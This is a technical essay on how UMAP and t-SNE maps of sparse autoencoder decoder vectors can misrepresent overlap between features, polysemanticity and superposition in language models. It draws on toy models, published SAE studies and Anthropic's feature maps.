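In an appendix, Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood-cell data and its impostor dataset. The two maps were qualitatively similar, but the clusters were in different positions, so UMAP lacks t-SNE's exact invariance. On the 200-point datasets, UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE and again produced very different pictures from nearly equal distances.

The difference on the blood cells probably arises because t-SNE and UMAP cancel different constants. Bergam and colleagues built the impostor by adding a constant to the *squared* distances, which t-SNE cancels. UMAP subtracts $\rho_i$ from the distance itself, so it cancels a constant added to the unsquared distances.

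UMAP was also less sensitive than t-SNE to what they call a poison point. They drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than any other point is, so the added point became their nearest neighbour and destroyed the two clusters in the t-SNE picture. A single poison point had a milder effect on UMAP's picture of a similar set of 1,000 points, though several together changed the clusters' shapes considerably.

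Maps of decoder vectors are less vulnerable to poison points, because a vector of length one can't be at the centre. If we average 4,096 random directions and rescale the result to length one, its cosine with a typical one of those directions is only about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 0.016$, too small to make it the nearest neighbour of most features.

Outliers are a bigger concern for feature maps. Bergam and colleagues proved that for large datasets t-SNE can't place a point farther from the others than about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the picture. In practice the gap was seldom above 0.2 times that width, however extreme the outlier. UMAP also hides outliers, and tends to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge. A feature direction that is nearly perpendicular to all the others still has a nearest neighbour, and UMAP gives that link full weight, so the feature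 can land in the middle of a group of features it has little to do with.

### Scaling every cosine

When UMAP uses cosine distance, as is natural for decoder vectors, it does have an exact invariance. Multiply the cosine between every pair of different features by a number $s$ between 0 and 1. The distance $\delta = 1 - \cos\theta$ becomes

$$\delta' = 1 - s(1-\delta) = (1-s) + s\delta .$$

The order of the neighbours doesn't change. The distance to the nearest one becomes $\rho' = (1-s) + s\rho$, so the constant $1-s$ drops out of the difference:

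$$\delta' - \rho' = s(\delta - \rho) .$$

UMAP then looks for the scale at which the weights reach their required total, and $\sigma' = s\sigma$ works, because

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{s(\delta-\rho)}{s\sigma}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta-\rho}{\sigma}\right) .$$

The neighbour graph is the same as before, including every weight. UMAP computes both its default starting layout and the pulls between dots from this graph, so with the same seed, the two maps should be identical apart from rounding errors and any differences in the approximate neighbour search.

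Take a feature with three neighbours, and set n_neighbors to 4, since the code counts the feature itself.

| | Strong overlap | Weak overlap ($s = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.090, 0.085, 0.080 |
| Angles | 26°, 32°, 37° | 84.8°, 85.1°, 85.4° |
| Cosine distances | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.910, 0.915, 0.920 |
| $\rho$ | 0.10 | 0.910 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.104 | 0.0104 |
| Weights | 1, 0.618, 0.382 | 1, 0.618, 0.382 |

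Interference is very different in the two columns. If the feature is active with strength 5, a later layer that projects onto the nearest neighbour's direction gets a false reading of 4.5 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. Researchers studying superposition usually want to know the size of this overlap, but the map is the same in both cases.

The same rescaling leaves t-SNE's affinities unchanged. For unit vectors, multiplying the cosines by $s$ multiplies every squared distance by $s$ and adds $2(1-s)$, and neither change affects the affinities.

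### Where the invariance breaks down

The rescaled directions may not fit in the original layer. You can construct them by multiplying each decoder vector by $\sqrt{s}$ and adding a coordinate of size $\sqrt{1-s}$ that no other vector uses. The resulting vectors have length one and the right cosines, but none is a linear combination of the others, so they need as many dimensions as there are features. A 512-neuron layer has room for an exact rescaled version of the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, which has 512 features, but not of their 4,096-feature dictionary.

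The size of the dictionary and the dimension of the layer also set a lower limit on the average overlap between features. By the Welch bound, any 4,096 unit vectors in 768 dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.0325. A researcher can calculate this limit before drawing a map. But UMAP's weights depend only on each feature's cosines with its few nearest neighbours, and these can differ widely between two dictionaries in the same layer.

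*Source code for umap.umap_* (McInnes) also sets a floor on $\sigma$ of 0.001 times the average distance in the point's neighbour list. For the weak-overlap case in the table, the floor is about 0.0007, well below the $\sigma$ of 0.0104. It would take effect only if $s$ fell below about 0.007, with all three cosines under 0.0065. Below that point, the weaker links would get more weight than the formula gives them, but the same features would remain linked.

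If the graph falls into disconnected pieces, McInnes's code also uses the original metric to arrange those pieces in the starting layout, so rescaling may change the gaps between them.

With UMAP's default Euclidean distance, the invariance is only approximate. The strong-overlap weights in the table become 1, 0.60 and 0.40, while the weak-overlap weights stay at about 1, 0.62 and 0.38. Damrich and Hamprecht showed that the exact weights have little effect on the layout of a large dataset, so a reader is unlikely to see the difference.

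DensMAP, which adds a density term to UMAP's loss, doesn't restore the missing scale either. The code computes a radius for each point from the original distances, takes the logarithms of these radii, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. One family of features may therefore look tighter than another on the map, but the map doesn't show how tight either one is.

The invariance also requires *every* cosine to shrink by the same factor. If only the Arabic-script features moved apart while the rest of the dictionary stayed the same, some of them would get new nearest neighbours, and the map could change a lot.

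### What random directions look like to UMAP

Suppose a dictionary consists of 4,096 directions drawn at random in a 768-dimensional space, the width of GPT-2 Small's activation vectors. The cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$. But each direction's nearest neighbour is the closest of 4,095 others, so its cosine is typically about 0.13, or 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. The fifteenth nearest has a cosine of about 0.10.

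These neighbours are meaningless, because another random draw would give every direction a different list. Yet at the default n_neighbors of 15, UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbour with a weight of 1 and makes the weights of its links total $\log_2 15 = 3.9$, just as it would in a dictionary full of near-duplicates. For a typical point, $\sigma$ is about 0.015, so a difference of 0.03 in cosine lowers the weight from 1 to about 0.14. This $\sigma$ is more than ten times the minimum the software allows, so the minimum doesn't affect the result.

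UMAP therefore amplifies small differences between nearly perpendicular directions until they count as much as large ones. The 200-point experiment covers this case, although distances in a random dictionary are less uniform. The dictionary's most similar pair has a cosine of about 0.19, so its squared distances differ from their average by up to 19%, rather than 1%. Some of its structure may survive small changes better than the theorems suggest, but that structure is meaningless.

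UMAP computes the distances between neighbouring features but does not show them on the map, so they are easy to recover. The function in McInnes's code that builds the graph also returns every point's $\rho$ and $\sigma$. With cosine distance, $1-\rho$ is the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour. A researcher could colour the dots by this cosine and compare it with the random level for a dictionary of the same size, which would at least show which features have neighbours closer than chance.

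### Cosines in real dictionaries

Real dictionaries usually overlap more than random ones, but how much more depends on the SAE's training. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries of 65,536 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. One was a BatchTopK SAE, a common design that keeps only the largest activations in each batch. The other, OrtSAE, added a training penalty for high cosines between decoder vectors. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times as high with BatchTopK as with OrtSAE, whose average was close to the random level.

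Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, so the random level for a dictionary of this size is about 0.09. That puts the BatchTopK average at roughly 0.24, or a little higher. Replacing the model's activations with either dictionary's reconstructions had nearly the same effect on its predictions, though OrtSAE's reconstructions were slightly less accurate.

So two good descriptions of the same layer can have very different amounts of overlap between neighbouring features. UMAP gives each feature the same total weight in both, so the map doesn't show the difference. This also makes it harder to measure a network's superposition from its SAE, because a high cosine between two decoder vectors may reflect the training penalty as much as the network. Korznikov and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs create some of the overlap by learning composite features. If "red" and "square" are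 perpendicular and the SAE also learns "red square" as their normalised sum, the new direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

Averages can hide a small group of near-duplicates. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. Nearest-neighbour cosines were again well above the random level, and few were extremely high. But some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary where the researchers checked these pairs, every such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens. On a map, a live feature and its dead duplicate would probably look like any other close pair.

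A feature's nearest neighbour may be almost identical to it or much less similar, but UMAP gives the link between them a weight of 1 either way. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features. For some features in the larger dictionary, the closest match in the smaller one had a cosine of 0.99, while for another it was only about 0.3. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close match. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the two features activated. A neighbour at 0.99 is therefore probably almost the same feature, but you can't assume that of a neighbour at 0.3.

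Features with related meanings don't always have similar directions. In each of two Gemini SAEs, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) picked out 22 features that detect words starting with "a" or with a pair of letters such as "ac". The median cosine between these features was 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in the one of 131,072. Most pairs in the larger dictionary are almost perpendicular. Many other features probably lie closer to each of the 22 by chance, so a map could easily scatter the group.

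### How many neighbours fit in a plane

A flat map has too little room even to show correctly which directions are neighbours. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) examines when a neighbour graph can be drawn so that all linked points lie closer together than some distance $r$ and all unlinked points lie further apart than some fixed multiple of $r$. The drawing can distort distances in any way that meets these two conditions.

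For nearly all graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points. It grows almost as fast for graphs in which every point has the same small number of links. Random graphs with built-in clusters still typically need a logarithmic number of dimensions to keep a strict gap between the distances of neighbours and non-neighbours, however distinct the clusters are.

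These results apply as the number of points grows without limit, and are of little use for a dictionary of ordinary size. With 4,096 points and 14 links each, the explicit lower bound of Snoeck and colleagues is about 1.4 when $r$ itself is the cutoff between neighbours and non-neighbours. A plane counts as 3 in their measure of dimension, and the bound doesn't exceed 3 until there are over 20 million points. The neighbour graph of a trained dictionary also isn't a typical random graph.

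A smaller example does apply to feature maps. Suppose one feature has a cosine of 0.4 with each of six others, which are perpendicular to one another and not on each other's lists of neighbours. This is possible because $6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.96 < 1$. In the plane, all six dots would have to be less than $r$ from the central dot and at least $r$ from each other. But with six dots around a centre, at least two are separated by an angle of 60° or less, measured from the centre. If both are less than $r$ from the centre, they are also less than $r$ from each other, so at most five dots can fit.

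A composite feature built from six unrelated ones would have roughly this geometry. UMAP would have to draw some of the six too close together or some too far from the composite. This crowding helps explain why UMAP kept only about a third of each point's nearest neighbours in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

### The case for these maps

These results don't show that the clusters people see are usually false. Bergam and colleagues point to earlier proofs, by Sanjeev Arora, Wei Hu and Pravesh Kothari (2018) and by George Linderman and Stefan Steinerberger (2019), that t-SNE draws round, sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data as separate clusters. The newer theorems concern the reverse inference, from clusters in a picture to well-separated clusters in the data. The earlier proofs also cover only t-SNE, and real data often fails their conditions. Zhirong Yang, Yuwei Chen and Jukka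 Corander (2021) found well-clustered real datasets that t-SNE didn't display properly even after reasonable tuning.

The wider dispute is mostly about biology, where these pictures are common. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023) that t-SNE and UMAP distort cell data so badly that they are unreliable even for exploration. Jan Lause and colleagues replied in 2024, stressing how useful the pictures are in practice. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and many colleagues then took a middle position in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), defending the pictures as a way to come up with hypotheses. Several of them, including McInnes, Damrich, Hamprecht and Kobak, built or analysed these methods, so they know the tools well but aren't neutral.

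Their best evidence is a list of things they noticed first on a map, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and duplicated or mislabelled samples. They also complain that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, even though forcing every point into a discrete group is arguably a larger distortion. They think this is because pictures are immediately convincing.

de Bodt and colleagues also explain why a method might discard distances deliberately. In high dimensions, distances tend to be nearly equal, so a picture that tries to reproduce all of them has little to work with. They compared several methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve every distance, produced a fuzzy picture without useful structure. UMAP and t-SNE produced clusters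 that matched recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

The invariance is useful for feature directions if training adds independent noise to each decoder vector. In a space with many dimensions, the noise in one vector is nearly perpendicular to everything else, so it mainly shrinks all the cosines by about the same factor. This is the rescaling derived above, which does not affect UMAP's output. Bergam and colleagues accept that t-SNE's invariance may be useful for the same reason. When they sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the original distances became more uniform as the number of dimensions increased, but t-SNE kept showing both clusters.

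Both sides largely agree that distances on the map should not be interpreted. De Bodt and colleagues advise against reading meaning into the gaps between clusters in t-SNE or UMAP pictures, and recommend leaving tick marks off the axes because "embedding distances are not interpretable". They also recommend testing any pattern seen on a map independently and not running further analyses on the two-dimensional coordinates. The defence of these maps works best when the question is which things belong together, because a shift common to all the distances is then irrelevant. That shift matters for superposition, because a dictionary's neighbouring directions interfere ten times as strongly when their cosines are 0.9 as when they are 0.09.

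## Small models whose superposition is known exactly

Nobody knows the true feature directions of a real language model, so we can't check a map of them for accuracy. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training small networks on features they had made up. The geometry of superposition in these networks is known exactly, so we can work out what UMAP would do with it.

### The model and the shapes it learns

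The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input $x$ to a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^TWx + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is.

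A network with five features and two dimensions represents more features as its inputs become sparser. When the inputs are dense, it gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Opposite directions work well because of the ReLU. If only feature $i$ is active, at full strength, the false reading on feature $j$ is $\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)$. This is zero when the inner product is negative, as long as the bias isn't positive. Opposite features do cancel when both are active, but sparse features are rarely active together. A positive inner product does add error, and the pentagon network learns slightly negative biases to reduce it.

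In a larger model, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network arranged features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsities. At other sparsities it formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Each shape had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, so features interfered only with others in the same shape. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such regular geometry is partly specific to their toy model.

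### Measuring superposition without a picture

To summarise one feature's row of $W^TW$, the matrix of inner products, Elhage and colleagues define the feature's dimensionality, which we can write as

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

$D_i$ measures what fraction of a dimension feature $i$ has to itself. If all the feature directions have the same length, $D_i$ is one divided by the sum of feature $i$'s squared cosines with every feature, including itself.

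- In an opposite pair, the cosines are 1 and −1. Their squares add up to 2, so $D = 1/2$.
- In a pentagon, the cosines are 1, 0.309 twice and −0.809 twice. The squares add up to $1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 2.5$, so $D = 2/5$.
- In a tetrahedron, the cosines are 1 and −1/3 three times. The squares add up to $4/3$, so $D = 3/4$.

The dimensionalities in each shape add up to the number of dimensions it occupies (1, 2 and 3). The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions available.

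*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) has a square in the numerator instead of the fourth power, which makes the result depend on the length of $W_i$. In a network with 160 features in 20 dimensions, Bal found values of about 0.08 and squared lengths of about 1.40, and suggested that this might be a separate kind of packing. The original formula gives about $0.08 \times 1.40 = 0.11$, which is close to the highest possible average, $20/160 = 0.125$, so the features are simply sharing the space almost evenly.

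The Welch bound, the lower limit on a dictionary's average overlap, comes from a short calculation. Take $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, with $n > m$. Their matrix of cosines has at most $m$ non-zero eigenvalues, and these add up to $n$, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least $n^2/m$. That sum also equals the sum of all the squared cosines. Removing the $n$ ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining $n(n-1)$ entries gives

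$$\text{root-mean-square cosine} \geq \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} .$$

For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, this limit is about 0.033, as mentioned earlier. The opposite pair, the pentagon and the tetrahedron each meet their limit exactly, so each is as spread out as possible by this measure.

Random directions come close to the bound, at 0.036, so the average overlap of a well-spread dictionary mostly reflects its size, which the researcher chose. The overlaps of individual features are more informative.

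### Which overlaps become links

If a 30-dimensional network fills its space with copies of one shape, each perpendicular to the others, features in different copies have a cosine distance of 1. With n_neighbors set to 15, UMAP links each feature to the 14 nearest others.

| Shape | Features in 30 dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Distances within the shape | Features of its own shape that each feature links to |
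|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 60 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Pentagon | 75 | 2/5 | 0.69 and 1.81 | 2 of 4 |
| Tetrahedron | 40 | 3/4 | 1.33 | 0 of 3 |

The two features in an opposite pair interfere as strongly as possible, but their directions are also as far apart as possible. UMAP instead links each one to 14 features that it doesn't interfere with. Since 58 features are tied at a distance of 1, rounding errors and the details of the search determine which 14 it links. The same thing happens with the tetrahedra. The neighbour graph contains none of the network's superposition, and any clusters on the map come from how the program broke the ties.

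UMAP represents the pentagon better, giving full weight to the links between each feature and its two nearest neighbours, the adjacent corners. Each feature's other 12 links go to unrelated features, with a weight of about 0.16 each. But UMAP leaves out the two far corners, whose overlap with the feature (−0.81) is much larger in magnitude than that of the adjacent corners (0.31).

This choice is reasonable if you want to know which features wrongly activate each other, because when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference and only positive overlaps cause errors. It doesn't help you measure how much superposition there is, since all three networks have more features than dimensions.

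The four corners of a single tetrahedron are all equally far apart, which is impossible for four points in a plane. If UMAP draws them as a square, the diagonals are 1.41 times as long as the sides, so the two diagonally opposite pairs of features look less related than the other pairs.

One remedy is to ignore the sign of the inner product. Elhage and colleagues drew graphs in which each connection's strength is the absolute value of the inner product, so opposite features are connected and perpendicular ones are not. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures how crowded a decoder vector is by its average absolute cosine with the vectors that overlap it most. A researcher could also give UMAP the distance $1 - |\cos\theta|$, which puts opposite directions at distance zero. The map would keep both members of an opposite pair together, but two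 neighbouring dots could represent either the same direction or opposite ones.

### The same kind of network trained on words

The features in these experiments were mostly independent of one another, whereas words in real text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 common words. Each input records which of those words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text, so the true features are still known. The researchers used UMAP to map the directions the network learned for each word.

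With 200 dimensions, the map has distinct clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions the clusters are weaker, but they return if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues propose that a network short of space places words that occur together near each other because their overlap can help the network reconstruct them.

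Superposition persisted even where clusters were weak. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found 4,073 words in superposition that only a non-linear decoder could recover to their standard, and 522 that a linear decoder could. The network with fewer dimensions had clearer clusters, which is the opposite of Ghanadian and colleagues' reading of dispersal as a hint of stronger superposition.

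### Does scatter mean polysemanticity?

Two made-up dictionaries show why position on a map can't settle whether features are polysemantic.

The first model has 768 perpendicular directions in a 768-dimensional layer, and each direction stands for one thing. The encoder and decoder use the same vectors, so each feature fires only on its own input. Every unit is monosemantic and there is no superposition. But every pair of directions is equally far apart, so UMAP has no real neighbours to preserve. If 20 of the features concern immigration, their dots will probably scatter across the map.

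The second dictionary has a tight group of five. Let $\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_4$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose that four unrelated kinds of text produce the activation vectors

$$\mathbf{d}_i = 0.95\,\mathbf{u} + 0.31\,\mathbf{v}_i .$$

Features 1 to 4 have encoder vectors $\mathbf{v}_1$ to $\mathbf{v}_4$ and decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_1$ to $\mathbf{d}_4$. Feature 1 fires only on the first kind of text, because $\mathbf{v}_1 \cdot \mathbf{d}_1 = 0.31$ and the inner products of $\mathbf{v}_1$ with the other three decoder vectors are zero. Feature 5 has $\mathbf{u}$ as both its encoder and decoder vector, so it fires on all four kinds with an activation of 0.95.

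All five decoder vectors have cosines of at least 0.90 with one another, so on a map of a larger dictionary they would probably form a tight clump. Four of the features are monosemantic and the fifth is polysemantic. If we replace the fifth feature's encoder vector with $\mathbf{v}_1$, that feature responds to only one kind of text, but the map of decoder vectors doesn't change.

A trained SAE might avoid this exact arrangement because the fifth feature is largely redundant. But unrelated inputs can share an output direction, as they do in Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron.

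A feature's position on the map doesn't tell us whether it is polysemantic. To find out, a researcher has to run varied text through the model and sample inputs from the feature's whole activation range, including the weak end. Sorting those inputs by subject then shows whether several unrelated subjects account for a substantial share. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the modern discussion of polysemanticity to similar examinations of what neurons fire on, including a 2020 study of a small language model in which neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

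Summary statistics are a weaker substitute. *Pre-Intervention Prediction* computes how often a feature fires and how evenly its activation spreads across contexts. A feature for commas would score high on both, even though it responds only to commas.

### Matching directions that never fire

An SAE feature may not detect a true feature even when its decoder vector perfectly matches that feature's direction. Bal tested this on a toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 of them well and dropping the other 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed vectors and paired each true direction with the decoder vector that had the highest absolute cosine with it. Bal counted a direction as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90.

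Bal then presented each true feature alone, in 500 samples, and checked whether the matching SAE feature fired. Next, Bal ablated the SAE feature by setting its activation to zero, and steered with it by forcing it on when the true feature was absent. For each intervention, Bal compared the change in the intended output with the average change in the other outputs.

The audit covered two SAEs, one that kept the 4 largest activations on each input and a deliberately poor one that kept 13. In the first experiments, 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matched features never fired. The abstract misleadingly says that up to 77% of features that pass the 0.90 threshold never fire. The 77% is a share of all 22 matched pairs, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed.

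The rerun, with a fully deterministic program, is a better guide:

| | SAE keeping 4 activations | SAE keeping 13 activations |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the match never fired | 2 | 3 |
| Cosines of those matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |

All five failures come from opposite pairs. True features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998, and the better SAE learned one decoder vector for the axis they share. Its encoder passes only positive values, so the SAE feature fires whenever feature 1 is present and never for feature 8. Because the matching ignored signs, Bal counted both as recovered. A map of this dictionary would show a single dot for both features.

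Ablating the SAE feature has no effect on feature 8, since the SAE feature was already at zero. But when Bal steered by forcing it to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. These features can therefore be used to produce feature 8, but not to monitor it.

The result depends on the unsigned metric, because a signed cosine would have shown that feature 8 pointed opposite to its supposed match. It also comes from a single training run of each SAE. With 13 activations kept, the SAE recovered about a tenth of the features in the first experiments and 18 of 22 in the rerun, so the exact rates are unreliable. The mechanism is more reliable, because it follows from two features pointing in opposite directions and an encoder that passes only positive values.

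Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of their matches never fired. One decoder vector was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That vector might be polysemantic, but Bal points out that the rough method of estimating each concept's direction could also explain the repeated matches.

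### Effects on the model's output

Even when a feature fires, its effect on the output may vary with context. Ablating it subtracts its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, so the change at that layer always lies along the same line. But later layers transform that change in ways that depend on the rest of the prompt.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent a feature's effect on the model's output is across contexts. They ablated features of three SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and recorded the change in the model's scores for every possible next token, in up to 64 contexts per feature. They classed a feature as having a single output direction if the changes from different contexts had an average pairwise cosine of at least 0.80.

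Of the 10,632 features with enough data that the team had selected for their role in recalling a city's country, only 25 had a single output direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

The team also selected features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Of 239 selections (a feature chosen for two tasks counts twice), three had a single output direction. This makes sense, because copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different tokens. The features were still important. In one task, ablating nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

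The study covers one layer of one model and uses strict thresholds, but it still limits what we can infer from a map of decoder vectors. Two neighbouring dots may represent nearly the same change at that layer, but each feature's effect on the output can vary so much that neither has a single effect to compare with the other's.

Hoang and colleagues also drew UMAP maps of the output effects, leaving out every feature that had too little data or whose effects fitted none of their categories. The maps therefore show about a third of the selections from the copying and similar tasks, and about a quarter of the features selected for recalling countries. Anyone who looked only at the maps would overestimate how often a feature's effects have a recognisable structure.

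## Anthropic's maps of a one-layer transformer and of Claude 3 Sonnet

Much of the practice of drawing SAE features with UMAP goes back to two Anthropic studies. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues mapped whole dictionaries of features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024, many of the same researchers mapped small neighbourhoods of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The two kinds of map look alike but support different conclusions.

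### Settings of the 2023 maps

Bricken and colleagues represented each feature by its decoder vector, which has 512 coordinates. Their smaller map puts 4,608 features in one plane, 512 from one dictionary and 4,096 from another. It uses an n_neighbors of 15, the cosine metric and a min_dist of 0.05. The larger map adds a dictionary of 16,384 features and lowers min_dist to 0.01.

All three SAEs were trained on activations from the same layer of the same model, so their feature vectors share coordinates and the team could embed them in one map. Separate maps would have had unrelated axes. If two SAEs learn nearly the same feature, the joint map should show two dots side by side.

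The team also clustered the features of the smaller map. They ran UMAP again, this time down to ten dimensions with a min_dist of 0.1, and applied HDBSCAN to the result with a minimum cluster size of three. Ten dimensions leave more room than two for keeping neighbours together, so they are a better basis for clustering. Because the clusters come from this separate run, two features can share a cluster and still lie apart on the two-dimensional map. The clusters aren't an independent check on the map, though, because the ten-dimensional run also discards the size of the cosines.

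The larger map would probably show tighter clusters than the smaller one even if nothing in the network's geometry produced them, because its min_dist is lower and its extra features change the neighbour graph. The smaller map contains four base64 features, so at least 11 of each one's 14 links go to features about something else. If the dictionary of 16,384 features adds 11 more base64 features, all 14 links can stay within the group, and the group can form a separate cluster. The team's discussion of clusters uses the larger map.

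### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one SAE feature with several more specific ones. In the dictionary of 512 features, a single feature seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 has three base64 features, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

The map shows that the base64 features from the different dictionaries form a cluster, but not how they divide base64 text among them. Bricken and colleagues studied that by examining the text itself. The three features together fire on roughly the same tokens as the single one. The letter and digit features predict almost the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives other digits much lower scores. The team thinks this is because the tokenizer merges adjacent digits into one token, so one digit token never follows another.

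The remaining feature followed no obvious rule. The team's first clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. They then decoded the strongest examples for all three features, and only this feature's contained readable text.

To follow families of features across dictionaries, the team compared activations using a masked cosine similarity. For each pair of features, they computed the cosine between the two features' activations on the tokens where one of them fires. They repeated this with the other feature's tokens, kept the larger value, and drew a link if it exceeded about 0.4.

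The masking is used because a specific feature fires on few of a general feature's tokens, which lowers the cosine between them. Suppose a general feature fires on 100 tokens and a specific one fires on 4 of them, both always with strength 1. The cosine over all the tokens is $4/(\sqrt{100}\sqrt{4}) = 0.2$, but over just those 4 tokens it is 1.

A threshold of 0.4 is lenient, however. If the general feature fires on only a fraction $p$ of the specific feature's tokens, again with equal strengths, the cosine on those tokens is $\sqrt{p}$, so an overlap of 16% is enough to link them. The team chose 0.4 to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing some of the richness of the splitting.

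Three features for technical writing in the smallest dictionary both split and merge in the larger ones, so the resulting graph isn't a tree. The more specific features also make more specific predictions. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose favours words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest dictionary, a version for machine learning favours "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra favours "quotient" and "subgroup".

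The smallest dictionary has a feature that fires on "P" at the start of a word, whatever the context. This feature looked like a mistake. For this family, the team found the more specific versions in the larger dictionaries by manual inspection rather than by the cosine measure.

Nearly all of the evidence for splitting comes from activations, predictions and reading. The map also suggests that the features in a family have similar directions, but a short list of their cosines could establish this more firmly. In 512 dimensions, the nearest of 4,607 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16 with it, and the cosines between base64 features should be well above that.

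### Do tight clusters mean close superposition?

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the network has an idealised set of "true features", many of which form groups of similar features in "very tight superposition". A small dictionary covers each group with a few broad features, and a larger one distinguishes more of the group's members.

The team thinks a network puts similar features where they interfere most because these features often have similar effects. For example, features that fire on full stops in different contexts might all predict a space and a capital letter, so they should push the neurons in similar ways. Confusing two such features then does little harm. The team's earlier toy models had nothing like these shared effects, which the team thinks is why real models have denser superposition.

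A tight clump on the map fits this account, but it would also appear if the SAE had split one network feature into several. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised split in which several SAE features share one decoder direction and divide the inputs between them, so they never fire together. Because the cosine between any two is 1, UMAP would draw them as tightly as it can, even though the network has only one feature there.

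Suvorikova and colleagues measure activation similarity by the cosine between two features' activations over all inputs. In the idealised split, a piece with a share $q$ of the original feature's squared activation has a similarity of $\sqrt{q}$ to the original and 0 to the other pieces. If base64 letters, readable text and digits had shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, their similarities to the original would be 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32, so without masking the digit feature would fall below a threshold of 0.4.

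They also prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even in an SAE that reconstructs its input exactly. Two features can have the same direction and never fire together, as in the split, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. The two measures are only weakly related in the vision model DINO, where *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found a correlation of 0.28 between how similar two features' directions are and how much the features fire together, which accounts for 8% of the variance.

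The base64 features can't all have exactly the same direction, which rules out the simplest version of the split. In a one-layer model, a feature's direct effect on the next-token scores is close to a linear function of its decoder vector, so features with identical vectors would favour the same tokens. The letter and digit features affect the scores for digits very differently, so their vectors can't be identical. The same argument applies to "the" in machine learning and in algebra. The best evidence for the team's conjecture therefore comes from the features' predictions rather than the map.

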